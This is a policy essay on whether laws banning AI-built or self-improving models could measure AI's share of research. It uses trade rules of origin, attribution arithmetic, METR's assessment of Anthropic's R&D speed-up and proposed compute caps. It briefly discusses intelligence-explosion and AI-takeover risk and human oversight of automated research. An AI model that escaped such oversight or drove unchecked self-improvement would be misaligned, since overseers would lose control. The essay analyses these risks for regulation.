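The researchers' share is log 2 ÷ log 3, or 63 per cent, and the agents' share is 37 per cent. The shares add up to 100 per cent regardless of who went first. The formula Tadepalli uses, in which labour and compute multiply, allows this kind of split. But it combines people and AI in a single labour term, so it doesn't give the separate shares that a law on AI content would need.

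The reply works if each contribution would have had the same proportional effect without the other. It fails for the 50-point example, where the agents achieve nothing alone. On any scale, removing the people eliminates the whole gain and removing the agents eliminates part of it, so the two shares must add up to more than 100 per cent.

Even when contributions multiply, someone has to choose the logarithmic scale. Customers care about what a model can do, which they might judge by a test score. Suppose the two methods together raise the score from 60 to 85, while the researchers' method alone would have raised it to 80 and the agents' method alone to 74.

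| Scale | Loss without AI | Loss without people | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency (1 to 3) | 50% | 75% | 125% |
| Logarithm of efficiency | 37% | 63% | 100% |
| Test score (60 to 85) | 20% | 44% | 64% |

The model would pass a 25 per cent limit only on the test score, where over a third of the gain is credited to neither method because either would have achieved it alone. Shares add up on the logarithmic scale, which is convenient for a regulator but doesn't make that scale the true measure of capability. A legislator who chose it would be adopting a convention, as trade negotiators did when they chose net cost over price for cars.

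The convention might be reasonable. In this example the Shapley value gives AI 37 or 38 per cent on all three scales, so a regulator who knew what each side could have done alone would have a fairly stable answer. The regulator doesn't know that, which is a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic.

### Decisions with two authors

A factory stands in one country, so a customs officer can say where each operation took place. A research decision may not belong so clearly to either a person or an AI. For example, a researcher asks an agent why a small model keeps failing in training. The agent suggests five causes. She rules out four and connects the fifth with a fault she saw years ago. The agent tests her hunch, finds it half right and proposes a fix. She simplifies the fix, and the developer adopts it. Even with the whole exchange on record, a reader could credit the fix to either the researcher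 or the agent.

Mukherjee and Chang, who wrote the copyright proposal about tainted models, argue that such cases defeat any test that depends on origin. They first made the argument, in its most cautious form, in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025), which describes separating the contributions as impossible in practice "in many cases". They applied the idea to copyright, patents and liability for harm in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026). They call the problem unmappability, "the practical impossibility of reliably attributing specific elements of an output" to a person or a machine.

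The argument starts from the observation that an AI agent's behaviour is partly random, depends on the earlier conversation, and adapts to the user's preferences. In the main example, a scholar gives a research agent a topic. If she keeps favouring peer-reviewed articles, the agent begins to favour them without being told. If she has emphasised comparative constitutional law before, the agent may add foreign cases she never asked for. She then gives new instructions based on what it found. An insight at the end of this process might come from the agent's own initiative, its imitation of her, or her response to its earlier work.

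Mukherjee and Chang contrast this with *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel whose author wrote the text and made the pictures with the image generator Midjourney. The US Copyright Office cancelled the original registration and issued a narrower one for the human-authored parts. It could separate the human and AI contributions because the generator only produced images. An agent that sets its own intermediate goals has no such fixed role. They argue that a rule that assumes separate origins will therefore either fail or need a preliminary test of whether the contributions are separable, which would be unworkable in ordinary projects.

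The description of the collaboration is convincing, but it doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Randomness makes an agent's behaviour hard to predict, while attribution concerns what the agent has already done. If an agent picks a learning rate partly at random, the log still shows that the agent picked it.

People and AI systems influence each other's ideas, which is a better reason to doubt the comparison. Mukherjee and Chang point out that even a perfect log "could not capture the conceptual origin of an idea". But many origin tests don't require tracing ideas. A customs officer needs to know where a bicycle frame was welded, not who designed it. A regulator could likewise record who launched each experiment, or measure how much compute the agents controlled. The impossibility of tracing an idea's origin is therefore a serious objection to a rule about who devised a central training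 method, but a much weaker one to a rule about spending or compute.

Researchers can also measure AI's overall effect without attributing any particular part of the work. In METR's randomised trial, participants with the newer model worked faster, and the evaluators didn't have to decide who had thought of each change to a program.

Someone could measure how often reviewers would be unable to attribute a decision by giving several independent reviewers the full records of 100 research decisions and checking how often they agreed. Mukherjee and Chang's proposed remedy applies only where origin remains unclear after "reasonable provenance practices", so they accept that records sometimes establish origin. Their proposal on tainted models depends on auditable records. The two proposals are consistent because it is easier to document which model a developer trained on another's outputs than to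 follow an idea through a conversation.

A regulator could create a third category for joint work, but would then have to decide how to count it. Suppose the example developer spent $200 million of its $350 million research labour budget on joint decisions, with $120 million going to researchers' time and $80 million to agents' work.

| Joint work counts as | AI share of research labour |
|---|---|
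| Human | 5.7% |
| Partly each, according to cost | 28.6% |
| AI | 62.9% |

The joint category could easily be larger than the other two combined. In the ratings that Anthropic published in September, AI led about 26 per cent of the company's research and at least collaborated with people on over 90 per cent, so nearly two thirds would fall into the joint category.

Mukherjee and Chang would treat human and AI work as equivalent whenever its origin is unclear, instead of trying to separate the contributions. The person who directed the project would own the copyright, and could also be the named inventor on a patent even if AI supplied the pivotal insight. For harm, they would make companies pay regardless of fault instead of searching for a cause. This makes sense when a court has to decide who owns something or who should pay. But a law on self-improving AI depends on the difference between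 human and AI work. If work of unclear origin counted as equivalent, the law could not apply to it, so a legislator who accepted the argument would have to regulate something other than origin.

### Share, pace and oversight

In trade, the share of a product's value added locally is close to what the government wants to increase. If a content rule moves $1,000 of car production from Asia to Ohio, workers and companies in Ohio earn most of that money. Supporters of a ban on AI self-improvement care about how fast AI systems improve and whether people can still oversee the process, but neither depends directly on how much of the work AI does.

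In one hypothetical laboratory, agents do 60 per cent of the research labour, mostly cleaning data and rerunning tests. Staff review the results, and the models improve no faster than before because experiments have to wait for chips. In another, agents do 5 per cent, but one of them finds a training method that halves the compute needed, and none of the staff fully understands why it works. A 25 per cent limit on the agents' share would stop the first laboratory and allow the second. Falling AI prices would make the second laboratory's share look even smaller.

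Anthropic measures AI's part in its research separately from oversight and compute, and a change in one needn't show up in the others.

Figures on code show that AI's share of the work is only loosely connected to the pace of the work. According to The Decoder, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code entering Anthropic's production codebase in the second quarter of 2026, and engineers shipped eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled Anthropic researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Redwood Research had earlier guessed at less than a doubling.

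The best outside evidence on pace is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which attributes most of a speed-up to AI but does not calculate AI's share of any model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and AI use.

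The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

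Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. The material Anthropic redacted includes the reasons for the 80 per cent figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the unpublished case is stronger than the public one, and he may be right, but outsiders cannot check.

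METR's 80 per cent is a share of the acceleration in progress, not of total progress. If Anthropic's models now improve at twice the old pace and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI accounts for 0.8 ÷ 2, or 40 per cent, of current progress. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one, so the calculation is worth repeating with those values.

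| Current pace compared with before | AI's part of current progress |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 18% |
| 1.4 times | 23% |
| 2 times | 40% |
| 3 times | 53% |

A 25 per cent limit falls well within this range. These percentages also leave out AI's help before the speed-up, and they measure only what Anthropic would lose without AI, although it would lose nearly everything without people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, although researchers saw "signs of life". A ban on models that improve themselves "on their own", the phrase in the reported summary of Khanna's bill, might therefore have missed a doubling in the pace of progress.

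Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the pace to the labour behind it. Cotra is at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Her estimate has four steps:

1. Progress comes from both training compute and better methods. If compute isn't growing any faster, a doubling of overall progress means that methods are improving about two to three times as fast.
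2. Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the increase needed today is larger, perhaps tenfold.
4. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is close to this figure.

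Cotra calls the tenfold estimate very uncertain. If it is right, nine tenths of Anthropic's effective research labour would disappear without AI. AI's share at the company in the second half of 2026 could then be 26 per cent (the research it led), 40 per cent (its part of current progress) or 90 per cent (its part of effective labour). These figures measure different things, so they can differ without any of them being wrong.

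A rule can refer directly to the pace of progress. As Cotra explains, one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, or that the company expect it to be. The speedup must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research, not to compute or other inputs. The policy requires a judgement about cause, but nobody has to calculate what share of a model is AI work.

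People still disagree about when a company has crossed such a line. In early November, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it, while the company had just stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) records a similar disagreement about the models the company had in July. METR agreed that these models posed low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

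Restricting research compute would avoid attribution altogether. Tadepalli thinks growth in this compute explains much of the acceleration, and concludes that this favours regulations restricting it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose audited disclosures of how companies use their chips, followed by a shift away from research that makes models more capable. In their illustration, such research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that capping it at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. They say this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

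The cap would apply whether people or agents ran the experiments, but an auditor would have to distinguish research on capabilities from research on safety, and that boundary could also be contentious. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between the two, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped the check partway through the assessment.

Origin rules do have one advantage over a rule about the pace of progress, which is that they can be applied to each model separately. Pace is a property of a series of models, so a regulator who finds that the pace has doubled still doesn't know which model to stop. But classifying models by origin is useful only if those with a high AI share are usually the ones that speed up progress or escape oversight, and nobody has shown that they are.

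### What made trade law's fictions tolerable

A defender of origin rules could say that these objections demand too much, because trade law also relies on fictions. Under roll-up, a pump with $40 of foreign parts counts as wholly North American. A Japanese loom counts as local when a Mexican mill uses it, and software written in India counts as American when a server in the United States compiles it. Customs officers accept these fictions because they need an answer that importers can predict, and a full inquiry into every product would never end.

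This answers the problems of dividing gains and classifying joint decisions well. A law could specify a logarithmic scale, divide joint work by cost and publish both choices in advance. The result would be no more arbitrary than the formula for a car's net cost. But trade law's fictions are tolerable partly because trade has features that a ban on AI-built models would lack.

The most important difference is that mistakes about origin usually cost little in trade. If a $30,000 car narrowly fails its origin test and the tariff is 2.5 per cent, the carmaker pays $750, still sells the car, and can get the money back if it later wins the dispute. If the example model narrowly failed under a ban, the developer could lose a $1 billion project. Wrongly passing a model would also matter more than wrongly passing a car, which costs the government $750, because the model could be the one the ban was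 meant to stop.

Mistakes in applying rules of origin are spread over a vast number of shipments, so a government that collects too little duty on some may collect too much on others, and its overall policy still works. A leading AI developer might release only a few major models a year, so if an attribution rule misclassifies one of them, there may be no other cases to balance it.

Companies often comply with a content rule by doing what it was meant to encourage. To raise a car's North American content, a company usually has to buy more parts from North American factories. But a developer could satisfy some of the AI rules by having an employee type a command or approve a summary, which would change almost nothing about how it does research. Trade law also has loopholes this easy to use, such as renting a server in the right country. When more is at stake, legislators may replace a lenient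 assumption with a harsh one, as Congress did when it presumed that goods from Xinjiang were the product of forced labour.

Governments also accepted many of the fictions as part of a bargain. One that disliked the rule on cars might accept it in return for a better rule on clothing. Governments with different purposes find it hard to agree on such conventions, as the unfinished WTO programme shows. In AI, supporters of a ban and developers that rely on agents would disagree about whether the law should limit AI research at all, so they would have little reason to accept each other's way of counting.

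Export controls are the best evidence against this explanation, because companies trade under them every day despite their crude tests and severe penalties. A single $5 chip can bring a $50 million machine under American rules, and a person who wilfully breaks those rules can go to prison for up to 20 years, the same maximum as in the Sanders bill.

They can do so partly because the consequences of a crude test are milder than they seem. A company can still sell a product that falls under the rules if the destination requires no licence, and can apply for a licence if it does. A company unsure how the rules classify its product can ask BIS before shipping. Criminal liability also requires a wilful violation, whereas the Sanders bill would punish reckless ones too. An AI law could likewise offer advance rulings and limit criminal penalties to wilful violations. But under an outright ban, a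 developer whose model failed the test couldn't apply for a licence.
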